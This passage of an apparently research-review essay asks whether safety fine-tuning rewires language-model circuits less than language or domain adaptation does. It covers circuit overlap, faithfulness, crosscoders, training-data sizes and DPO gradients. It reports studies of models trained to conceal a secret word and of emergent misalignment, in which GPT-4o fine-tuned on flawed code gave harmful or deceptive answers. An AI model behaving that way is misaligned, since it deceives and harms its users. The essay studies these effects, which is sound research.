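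These details also weaken the study's claim that safety training disturbs mostly early layers. By cosine similarity, safety training changed features more at layer 22 than at layer 7, and so did the other tasks. The early-layer claim is based on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. To get those counts, the study broke the change in activations into its main directions, picked out the directions that switched unusually many features on or off, and listed the ten most affected features for each direction. The totals therefore reflect three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is weak evidence that safety training works differently from other fine-tuning.

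### Overlap between two circuits

A more direct approach is to extract a circuit from each model and count the units they share. Depending on the study, a unit may be an attention head, a neuron or a connection. The usual summary is the Jaccard score, the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a model has 100,000 units and two circuits each contain 1,000 of them. If both circuits were random, each unit in one would have a 1% chance of being in the other, so they would share about 10. Together they would cover about 1,990 different units, which gives a Jaccard score of 10/1,990, or about 0.005.

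Now suppose they share 400 units. Together they contain 1,600 different units, so the score is 400/1,600, or 0.25. That is about 50 times the chance score, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But 600 of the 1,000 units in each circuit are missing from the other. If one circuit came from before training and the other from after, a researcher could use the same 0.25 to claim significant reuse or to claim that training replaced most of the circuit.

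We also need to know how well two circuits match when the model has not changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 random resamples of the same test data and extracted a circuit from each. The average Jaccard score between circuits, across models and tasks, was 0.561. In the example above, that corresponds to about 720 shared units out of 1,000, so a before-and-after overlap of 400 would need to be compared with 720 rather than 1,000.

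The baseline depends on what varies between extractions. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts, the average rose to about 0.79 or 0.80. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the extraction settings lowered the score far more. For one task in the chat version of Llama, a circuit found with one scoring method scored only 0.071 against a typical circuit from the other settings. These circuits were tiny, so a few differences could change the score a lot, but the model was the same in every case.

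Studies also report overlap in different ways. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) extracted circuits containing 5% of a model's parameters and found that circuits from different datasets shared 13% to 18% of their parameters, compared with 5% for a random circuit. These percentages are shares of one circuit, so the 18% is a different quantity from a Jaccard score of 0.18 in another study. As Jaccard scores, the overlaps would be roughly 0.07 to 0.10, against a chance level of about 0.03.

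Low overlap doesn't prove that training built a new circuit either, because a model may contain several circuits that can do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences also used to test OLMo-2. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time when run alone. They shared 96 connections, for a Jaccard score of 0.041. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

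Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differed, so ordinary extractions from one model would not usually diverge this much. But their result leaves open the possibility that training shifts a model's reliance from one existing circuit to another. In a before-and-after study that measured only overlap, this would look like the formation of a new circuit.

### How the size of the units changes the answer

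Overlap also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colors, and two sets of science exam questions. It extracted each circuit at two levels. The coarse level used whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately), with 234 to 1,188 of these components per model. The fine level used the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, which numbered at least 229,000.

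For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers then measured *consistency*, which is how much of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured *specificity*, which is how much more performance on a task drops when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

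| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency across examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The coarse circuits recurred reliably but were hardly specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were task-specific, but they changed from one example to the next. Much of the overlap between coarse circuits came from general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

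This could create a false contrast between language and safety. Comparing whole components before and after language training would probably show high overlap, and comparing neurons before and after safety training would probably show low overlap, even if both kinds of training had changed the model equally. The language evidence from Gidi and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, because they scored only attention heads and found much weaker similarity between languages that mark agreement differently. But they reported correlations between scores, which can't be converted into Jaccard overlap.

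The choice of scoring method mattered even more than the task. Coarse circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when scored with a single method, while circuits for the same task scored with two different methods averaged only 0.23. Random circuits containing a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05, so 0.56 is well above chance, but it is only weak evidence that two tasks share a specialized mechanism. Testing for one also requires a comparison with an unrelated task. These figures come from fairly small models and short answers, and they may differ for tasks such as writing a full refusal.

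### Running the old circuit inside the new model

Overlap shows where two circuits are, but not whether either can do the work. Faithfulness tests this by switching off everything outside a circuit and measuring how much of the model's behavior remains. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a precise version for connections between components. For verb agreement, the procedure is:

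1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers plural verbs to singular ones. Call this $b$.
2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet" and record the same preference, $b'$.
3. Run it on the first sentence again, but replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with those from the second sentence. Record the preference, $m$.
4. Compute the faithfulness, $(m-b')/(b-b')$.

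If $b$ is 0.8, $b'$ is −0.6 and $m$ is 0.52, the faithfulness is 1.12/1.4, or 0.8. The circuit preserves 80% of the difference made by having a singular rather than a plural subject.

Hanna and colleagues found that overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated across pairs of tasks, but moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly for individual pairs. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (such as "gems" for "diamonds") had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

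Researchers test reuse after fine-tuning by finding a circuit in the original model and running the same components in the fine-tuned one. Prakash and colleagues did this for box tracking and defined faithfulness more simply, as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. They replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages. Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero, which is good evidence that the original heads still mattered.

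However, they left all the MLP blocks running, because they were studying how heads move information between tokens. The test would miss new processing inside those blocks. A high score also doesn't show that each head still has the same function, since the new model runs those heads with its own weights. Prakash and colleagues needed separate experiments to establish that the heads' functions had stayed the same.

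Dividing by total performance can also hide what training added. In the arithmetic-tuned models, the old circuit recovered nearly 90% of total accuracy but less than half of the gain from training, so the share of the gain is the better measure here.

This difference matters when comparing language with safety. A model that already handles grammar well can get a high faithfulness score after language training even if everything it gained came from new components. A base model that rarely refuses has little performance to carry over, so the old circuit would have to explain nearly all of the change to score as high. Researchers might instead find a refusal circuit in the safety-trained model and run it in the base model, but this tests whether those components could already produce refusals, not whether the trained model still relies on its old ones.

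### Feature dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It learns one dictionary from the activations of both and gives each feature two vectors, one for its contribution to the base model and one for its contribution to the fine-tuned model. Researchers can look for mechanisms that fine-tuning added by finding features whose base vector has shrunk to zero, but some of these features may also exist in the base model.

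Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined the standard method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Its training penalizes long arrows to keep the dictionary simple, and they found two ways this penalty can produce a false "chat-only" feature. In *complete shrinkage*, the feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base arrow to zero. In *latent decoupling*, the base model has the same information, but the dictionary describes it there with a different combination of features.

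To detect such cases, they took each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated the multiple of it, $\beta$, that best matched the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the two:

$$\nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is essentially absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The standard crosscoder had labeled 3,176 features chat-only. Minder and colleagues used versions of this ratio that separate the two errors and found that most of these features were not specific to the chat model.

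To fix this, the researchers used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on arrow length and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features across each batch of text. Most of the chat-only features it found passed the test, and they also mattered for behavior. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the more chat-specific half of the selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This reduced the gap in early next-token predictions by 50%, compared with only 6% for the less chat-specific half. Several of the features respond to different kinds of request the model should refuse.

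But the dictionary captured only part of what chat training had changed. Over full responses, the information it failed to reconstruct reduced the prediction gap slightly more than its features did. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that now activates in different situations. This limitation, which is central to the safety argument, means that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new circuit from rerouting.

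The opposite error is a risk when training changes the model only a little. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary crosscoders, including those with BatchTopK, use their limited features to represent what the two models share, since that accounts for most of the activity they reconstruct. A crosscoder can therefore miss a rare change that has a large effect on behavior.

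Their version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. If $\Delta$ is the actual difference and $\hat{\Delta}$ the crosscoder's prediction, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}=\lVert \Delta-\hat{\Delta}\rVert^2$$

The crosscoder reserves 20% of its dictionary for shared features, and only the remaining features can contribute to $\hat{\Delta}$. Its training text also includes responses written by each model, which makes differences between the models easier to detect. Kassem and colleagues tested the crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, including some trained to believe false facts or conceal a secret word. Strengthening or weakening the features it found changed the trained behavior more effectively than doing the same with other crosscoders' features. The crosscoder performed about as well as a simpler method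 that examines activation differences directly.

Delta-Crosscoder is designed to favor differences, so it is good for finding a small change but poor for judging how much of a model changed. A language study that used a standard crosscoder and a safety study that used Delta-Crosscoder could reach opposite conclusions just because their methods differed. The ten models also had unusually narrow training, so results from them are weak evidence about ordinary safety fine-tuning.

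### A checklist for comparing the two kinds of result

The Japanese, Basque and 29-language studies don't line up with the fine-tuning study on most of these points, so their results can't yet show that one kind of training changes circuits more than the other. A fair comparison would need to:

1. Compare models before and after training in both cases, and check whether the "before" model has already had safety training.
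2. Use the same units, circuit size, extraction method and way of switching off other components.
3. Report overlap alongside three baselines: random circuits, repeated extractions from the unchanged model, and circuits for an unrelated task.
4. Run the old circuit in the new model, and report how much of the gain it explains as well as its total score.
5. Check whether any apparently new feature was already present in the base model, and whether strengthening it there produces the behavior.

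## Comparing the amount of training data

The second step of the argument is that safety fine-tuning uses far less data than language or domain adaptation, and the third is that less data means less new machinery. Published training recipes show that the second step is true of the examples that teach a model to refuse, but not of post-training as a whole. The third step is harder to defend, because the size of a dataset limits how much information training can add, but not how much that information reorganizes the model or how widely it affects behavior.

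### Published counts

The table lists the adaptation runs from earlier sections with published token counts, plus two on code and mathematics from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024).

| Starting model | New material | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Japanese (the Swallow model) | 100 billion |
| OLMoE | Seven languages, including English | 35 billion |
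| Llama 2 7B | Python code | up to 20 billion |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematical web pages | up to 20 billion |
| Llama 2 7B | Basque | 4.7 billion |

Few developers publish their safety data, but two open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI list every source of prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how to turn Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models that the institute trained from scratch. The family includes Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both recipes draw their safety prompts from the same three collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Adding up the prompts from these collections gives the following totals.

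| Recipe and stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, preference | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

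These are far larger than LIMA's 13 safety examples but still small in tokens. Ettinger and colleagues list 3.4 billion tokens for the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and 45.4 billion for the Think model, but give no separate figure for safety. If safety examples were as long as the average example, they would come to about 170 million tokens for Instruct and 1.8 billion for Think. Both estimates are probably too high, especially for Think, because long mathematics solutions raise its average example length. The Instruct estimate is less than a hundredth of the Python run, and the Think estimate is more than a third of the Basque run.

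Developers also train a model on its safety data more than once. The Instruct model starts from the supervised Think model, so the 7-billion-parameter version trains on the Think data twice, the Instruct data twice and the preference pairs once. In total, it trains on a safety prompt about 427,000 times. Many of these are repeats, since every stage draws on the same three collections.

It is also hard to say which data counts as safety data. The three collections contain harmless requests as well as harmful ones, partly to keep the model from refusing too often, and CoCoNot also covers requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Ordinary instruction data also contains refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety training, reused Olmo 3's instruction data but first removed every reply that opened with a refusal. It also added short harmless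 requests, because its safety data would otherwise have paired short requests almost only with refusals. It then trained Llama and Olmo models on 400,000 rows of this mixture, and counting only refusals might leave out most of those rows.

An experiment in *Tulu 3* suggests that models get much of their safe behavior from sources other than safety training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full supervised mixture scored 93.1 on a set of safety tests. When trained without the three safety datasets, it still scored 74.7, and most other skills stayed about the same. So the 111,000 safety prompts account for about 18 points. The rest must come from the base model, the other 828,000 prompts or how the tests award points.

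The second step therefore holds for refusal datasets but not for modern post-training pipelines. Olmo 3 Think's supervised stage alone used more tokens than the adaptation of OLMoE to seven languages, and nearly ten times as many as the Basque run. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) says that developers often post-train at scales that "rival early pretraining". A refusal dataset is only a small part of post-training, so its size doesn't show that all of post-training is shallow.

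### One model, two amounts of data

Biderman and colleagues come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They trained the same base model, Llama 2 7B, on code and on mathematics, with a large and a small dataset for each. The large datasets were raw text for continued pretraining. The small ones were questions with model answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. The large code dataset is more than 270 times the size of the small one.

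They also trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. LoRA, the method behind the Goat model, learns only an addition to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma AB$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $A$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $\gamma$ sets the scale of the change. The *rank* $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training less than 1% as many numbers as the matrix contains. If a low-rank addition works as well as full fine-tuning, the task must require only a change of fairly low rank.

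The table shows each method's best scores. HumanEval contains short programming problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Coding questions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
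| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

With the small datasets, LoRA matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning, although it needed a high rank of 256 to do so on the coding questions. At rank 16, a more usual setting, it reached only 35.8% on HumanEval after four passes over the data. With the large datasets, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning even at rank 256, and the gap grew with more training. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the best LoRA model was about as good as a fully fine-tuned model after 4 billion.

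Biderman and colleagues then measured the rank of the changes that full fine-tuning made during the Python run. They subtracted the old weights from the new ones and counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the difference. After 250 million tokens, the rank was already 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA setup, and it rose as training continued.

These results give the third step some support, since the smaller datasets produced gains that a simpler change to the weights could match. But the rank analysis covers only continued pretraining, so it can't show that instruction tuning produces low-rank changes when the training method doesn't restrict their rank. High rank is not a sign of deep change, because adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern. A low-rank change can still alter a circuit, as Goat's enlarged box-tracking circuit shows.

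The datasets also differed in more than size. The questions and answers resembled the test problems much more closely than the raw text did, which probably explains why 73 million tokens of them raised the HumanEval score far more than 20 billion tokens of Python. None of the datasets concerned safety, and training on refusals could have a different effect from training on either the coding or the mathematics questions.

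### Side effects and the amount of data

Biderman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a smaller dataset can do more damage to a model's other abilities, so less data does not always mean less change. They averaged the models' scores on three general tests of common sense and science. The average was 0.545 after full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of Python, but 0.414 after full fine-tuning on the coding questions, which came to only about 1.2 billion tokens even when repeated up to 16 times.

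Harmon and colleagues looked for such losses in almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training. An average score can hide these losses, because a model may start getting some questions right while getting others wrong. So they counted the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. They called a loss of 10% to 20% of questions moderate.

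Instruction tuning and continued pretraining on code or mathematics both caused low to moderate forgetting. Further training an instruction-tuned model on a small set of reasoning examples changed little in either direction. Larger reasoning sets had mixed effects that no single factor explained. Very small datasets may therefore leave most of a model's answers unchanged, but among larger datasets, size poorly predicts how many answers will change. These are changes in behavior, and Harmon and colleagues point out that a model may fail to produce an answer it still has stored.

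More data doesn't always strengthen the trained behavior. Tülu 3's preference stage included more than 60,000 safety prompts, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 before that stage to 87.2 after it. The other prompts in the mixture may have outweighed the safety ones.

### An early formula for the value of fine-tuning data

Researchers had tried to work out how much a given amount of fine-tuning data is worth before anyone proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch and others had already learned from ordinary text. For each pretrained model, the researchers estimated how much additional Python a new model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well. They called this the effective data transferred,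 $D_T$. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it closely followed a simple formula:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. For models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, the constants were $k = 1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

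For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, so pretraining helped as much as nearly 500 times the Python the model saw. The measured curves for this case suggest something closer to 1,000 times. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, $D_T$ grows by only about half, because $10^{0.18}$ is roughly 1.5. Relative to the size of the dataset, pretraining therefore helps much more when the dataset is small.

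When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to $2.1\times10^5$ and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller $\alpha$ as a sign that the pretraining and fine-tuning data are more alike.

The formula helps explain why a small dataset can have a large effect, since most of the knowledge behind the improved predictions came from pretraining. That fits the idea of reuse, though the formula describes prediction error, not circuits, and is based only on next-token prediction in Python. Pretraining can also hurt performance. When the smallest models had plenty of Python to train on, those pretrained on text ended up worse than those trained from scratch, as though their old weights had become hard to adapt.

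Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried more varied material. Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model, taken from 15 points in its pretraining, on five small datasets and fitted a different formula:

$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right)f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $L$ is prediction error, $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. The exponents are not the same constants as in the earlier formula. $E$ is the error that remains however much data there is. $G$, the transfer gap, represents error that more pretraining can't remove but more fine-tuning data can.

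The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented universe. These values are hard to interpret on their own. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, probably because it contains little structure a model could learn. But the values suggest that how useful a given amount of data is depends heavily on what the model already knows about the subject, so a thousand refusals and a thousand Basque sentences should not be treated as equal amounts of training.

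### Measuring adaptation in bits

A token that the model would have predicted anyway teaches it almost nothing, so bits are a better unit than tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure adaptation this way. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of task $T$ at score $\delta$ is

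$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. The weights don't count toward the program's length, so the formula measures only what someone has to add to the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest require a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

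No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest possible length. Some programs contain a compressed prompt. Others contain compressed training examples, which the program unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before it answers. The longest contain the weights of a LoRA-style adapter. Prompts worked best in very short programs, training examples in medium-length ones, and stored weights in long ones.

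A program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A program that short could not teach French to a model that had never seen any, so the model had evidently learned a lot of French in pretraining, and the program made it use that knowledge. Similarly, a program of 4,358 bits brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the grade-school mathematics test, on which none of the pretrained models had scored above 29.6%.

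The highest scores required much longer programs. On a test of following precise instructions, models reached their best results with roughly 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), though one estimate for Olmo 3 7B is 25 million. On mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving until about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of a complete new set of weights for the model, so it may reflect an inefficient way of storing the solution more than the difficulty of the task.

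Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on post-trained models. These models came close to their best scores with very short programs, and extending the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had evidently moved most of the necessary information into the weights. The models' developers had included training data for both tests, which may explain part of the result.

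None of the tasks was about safety, so the measurements can't show how long a program safe behavior requires. Refusing obvious requests for harmful instructions might take a very short program, like the French translation, while judging ambiguous requests well might take a much longer one.

### A rough estimate for safety data

The same idea gives a rough estimate of how much information a safety dataset contains. If a model assigns a token probability $p$, storing that token with the model's help takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability near 1 takes almost none. Refusals are repetitive, so one bit per token is a reasonable assumption for them. For text in a new language or field, we can assume two bits per token.

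A set of 5,000 refusals of 100 tokens each then contains 500,000 bits, or about 62 kilobytes. A continued-pretraining corpus of 20 billion tokens contains 40 billion bits, or about 5 gigabytes, which is 80,000 times as much.

The Basque-only run provides a check on the two-bit assumption. Its perplexity fell from the equivalent of about 4.6 bits per token to 1.8, so its 4.7 billion tokens contain between 1.1 and 2.7 gigabytes of information. Two bits per token is therefore about right for the later part of training. The refusal figure is more likely to be too low for a modern recipe. At one bit per token, the estimated 170 million tokens of safety data for Olmo 3 Instruct would contain about 21 megabytes.

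These dataset sizes limit what training can add. Anyone with the base model, the compressed dataset and the training script, including its random settings, could rerun the training and get the same fine-tuned model. Because the script is short, training can't add much more information to the base model than the dataset contains. In reinforcement learning, the dataset includes the rewards. A model can't learn Basque from 62 kilobytes, or everything it needs to recognize a dangerous chemical or a fraudulent scheme from 5,000 short refusals, so most of the knowledge needed for those refusals has to come from pretraining.

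Even with this limit, the refusal training dataset isn't too small to cause structural change, though that doesn't show that it does. In a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the simplest LoRA addition, with a rank of 1, consists of 8,192 numbers, which take up 8 kilobytes at eight bits each. So 62 kilobytes can hold seven such additions in full, which might be enough to connect existing components in a new way.

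Repeated passes over the same data show the difference between information and change most directly. Training on the same examples 16 times instead of once barely lengthens the program, since only one number in the script changes. But the models that Biderman and colleagues trained tended to forget more with each additional pass, so they kept moving away from their starting point even though the information in the dataset stayed the same.

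We also can't infer from the estimate how long safety behavior lasts. An "elasticity" theorem and alignment training on hundreds of millions of tokens are more relevant to that question.

### When a small dataset has broad effects

The insecure-code experiments described earlier are the best-known example of a small dataset having a large effect. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote flawed code without mentioning the flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. Researchers call this result *emergent misalignment*.

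The amount of data still made some difference. The effect was weaker when the researchers used only 500 distinct examples but kept the total number of training steps the same. The meaning of the examples mattered too. In one version, users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant gave similarly flawed code. Models trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned. The two datasets had the same size and much the same answers, so nobody could have predicted from token counts which would change the model's behavior elsewhere.

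Marks and colleagues favor the explanation that fine-tuning selects among characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to secretly insert security flaws, so training a model to insert them makes it more likely to play malicious characters in general. The internal feature that this training amplified in GPT-4o fits that explanation. Selecting a character takes little information if the model can already play it, but the choice can affect almost anything the model writes.

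If this account is right, emergent misalignment contradicts the argument's claim about breadth but not its claim about rerouting. In the same way, a few thousand refusals could make a cautious and considerate character more likely in all kinds of conversation. But that explanation requires the base model to have learned such a character already. Where it hasn't, training would have to build some of the behavior itself, and even a 62-kilobyte dataset is large enough to specify a little of it.

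## Comparing what each kind of training rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. The loss and the target text determine the direction of these adjustments and when they shrink toward zero.

### How long each objective keeps pushing

Continued pretraining uses the next-token loss. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, a model with weights $\theta$ has the loss

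$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Differentiating the loss shows that each example pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. At $p=0.99$ the push is 0.01, and at $p=0.28$ it is 0.72.

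The Llama 2 model trained only on Basque ended near the second figure. Its final perplexity was 3.58, which means it gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 0.28. So after 4.7 billion tokens, ordinary Basque text was still producing large errors. Some of these errors can't teach the model anything, because nobody can predict every next word, and once the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, the gradients from different examples cancel out. But the model can keep learning from its errors on rare words, names and facts for a long time. The long Python run in the LoRA comparison fits this, since the rank of the weight changes was still rising late in training.

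Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write out its loss, which compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_+$ and rejected answer $y_-$, define the margin

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]$$

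The constant $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\right]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how much the pair contributes to the update, and it shrinks quickly as the margin $m$ grows.

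| Margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

A modest change in token probabilities can produce a margin of 4. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers are 100 tokens long, it is enough to raise the probability of each preferred token by about 22% and lower that of each rejected token by about 18%. The pair's weight is then less than a twentieth of its starting value. The margin measures improvement over the frozen copy, not the absolute lead, so every pair starts at a weight of 0.5, even if the original model already gave the preferred answer a much higher probability.

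DPO on a fixed set of pairs should therefore have little left to change in the model much sooner than training on a new language would. A training run by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this. They prepared 24,576 pairs to make a model less toxic, but the model's loss on held-out pairs stopped improving after about 6,000.

Supervised training on refusals uses the next-token loss, usually counting only the tokens of the answer, and its training signal can fade in much the same way. Once a model predicts a stock refusal with near certainty, each further copy changes the weights very little. So the early fading has as much to do with how repetitive the target is as with the loss formula.

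These calculations only partly support the argument that safety training changes little. They describe how long the training pressure lasts, but not what the model learns during that time. Developers can also renew the pressure by adding new kinds of attack to the training set, much as adding a new topic to a language corpus does.

### Keeping concepts or changing the response

The two kinds of training also differ in what the model can keep. Training on a new language directly rewards reusing concepts. Most of what a Basque text describes also appears in English text, so a model can lower its next-token loss by keeping its concepts of dogs, debts and elections and learning Basque words and grammar for them. Refusal training keeps the language the same but changes the response. A base model that can explain how to pick a lock already understands the question, and training has to connect that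 understanding to a polite refusal.

This argument from the training objectives simplifies both kinds of training. Text in a new language also contains new facts, and safety training includes borderline requests that the model may not understand well enough to judge. Still, the argument implies that language training should leave shared concepts in place and concentrate its changes where the model reads or writes particular words, which is roughly what happened to the routing in OLMoE. Safety training should change what the model does with its knowledge of harmful subjects without removing that knowledge.

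If that is right, the analogy between the two kinds of training is weaker than it looks, even where its conclusion is correct. When a language-adapted model reuses its old concepts, this shows that those concepts were useful for predicting new text, but it gives no direct evidence about how a model would link an old concept to a response it rarely gave before.

### What researchers found in 2024

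Two 2024 studies looked for the second pattern inside models, and both found something like it. They are now mainly of historical interest because one used GPT-2 and the other relied largely on an artificial language.

Lee and colleagues began by locating toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then looked for the model's own weights that pointed in the same direction as the classifier. Each neuron in an MLP block has a *key* vector $k_i$, which determines when the neuron fires, and a *value* vector $v_i$, which it adds to the model's activity when it does:

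$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function. Several value vectors promoted swear words and insults, and subtracting one of them from the model's activations made its output less toxic.

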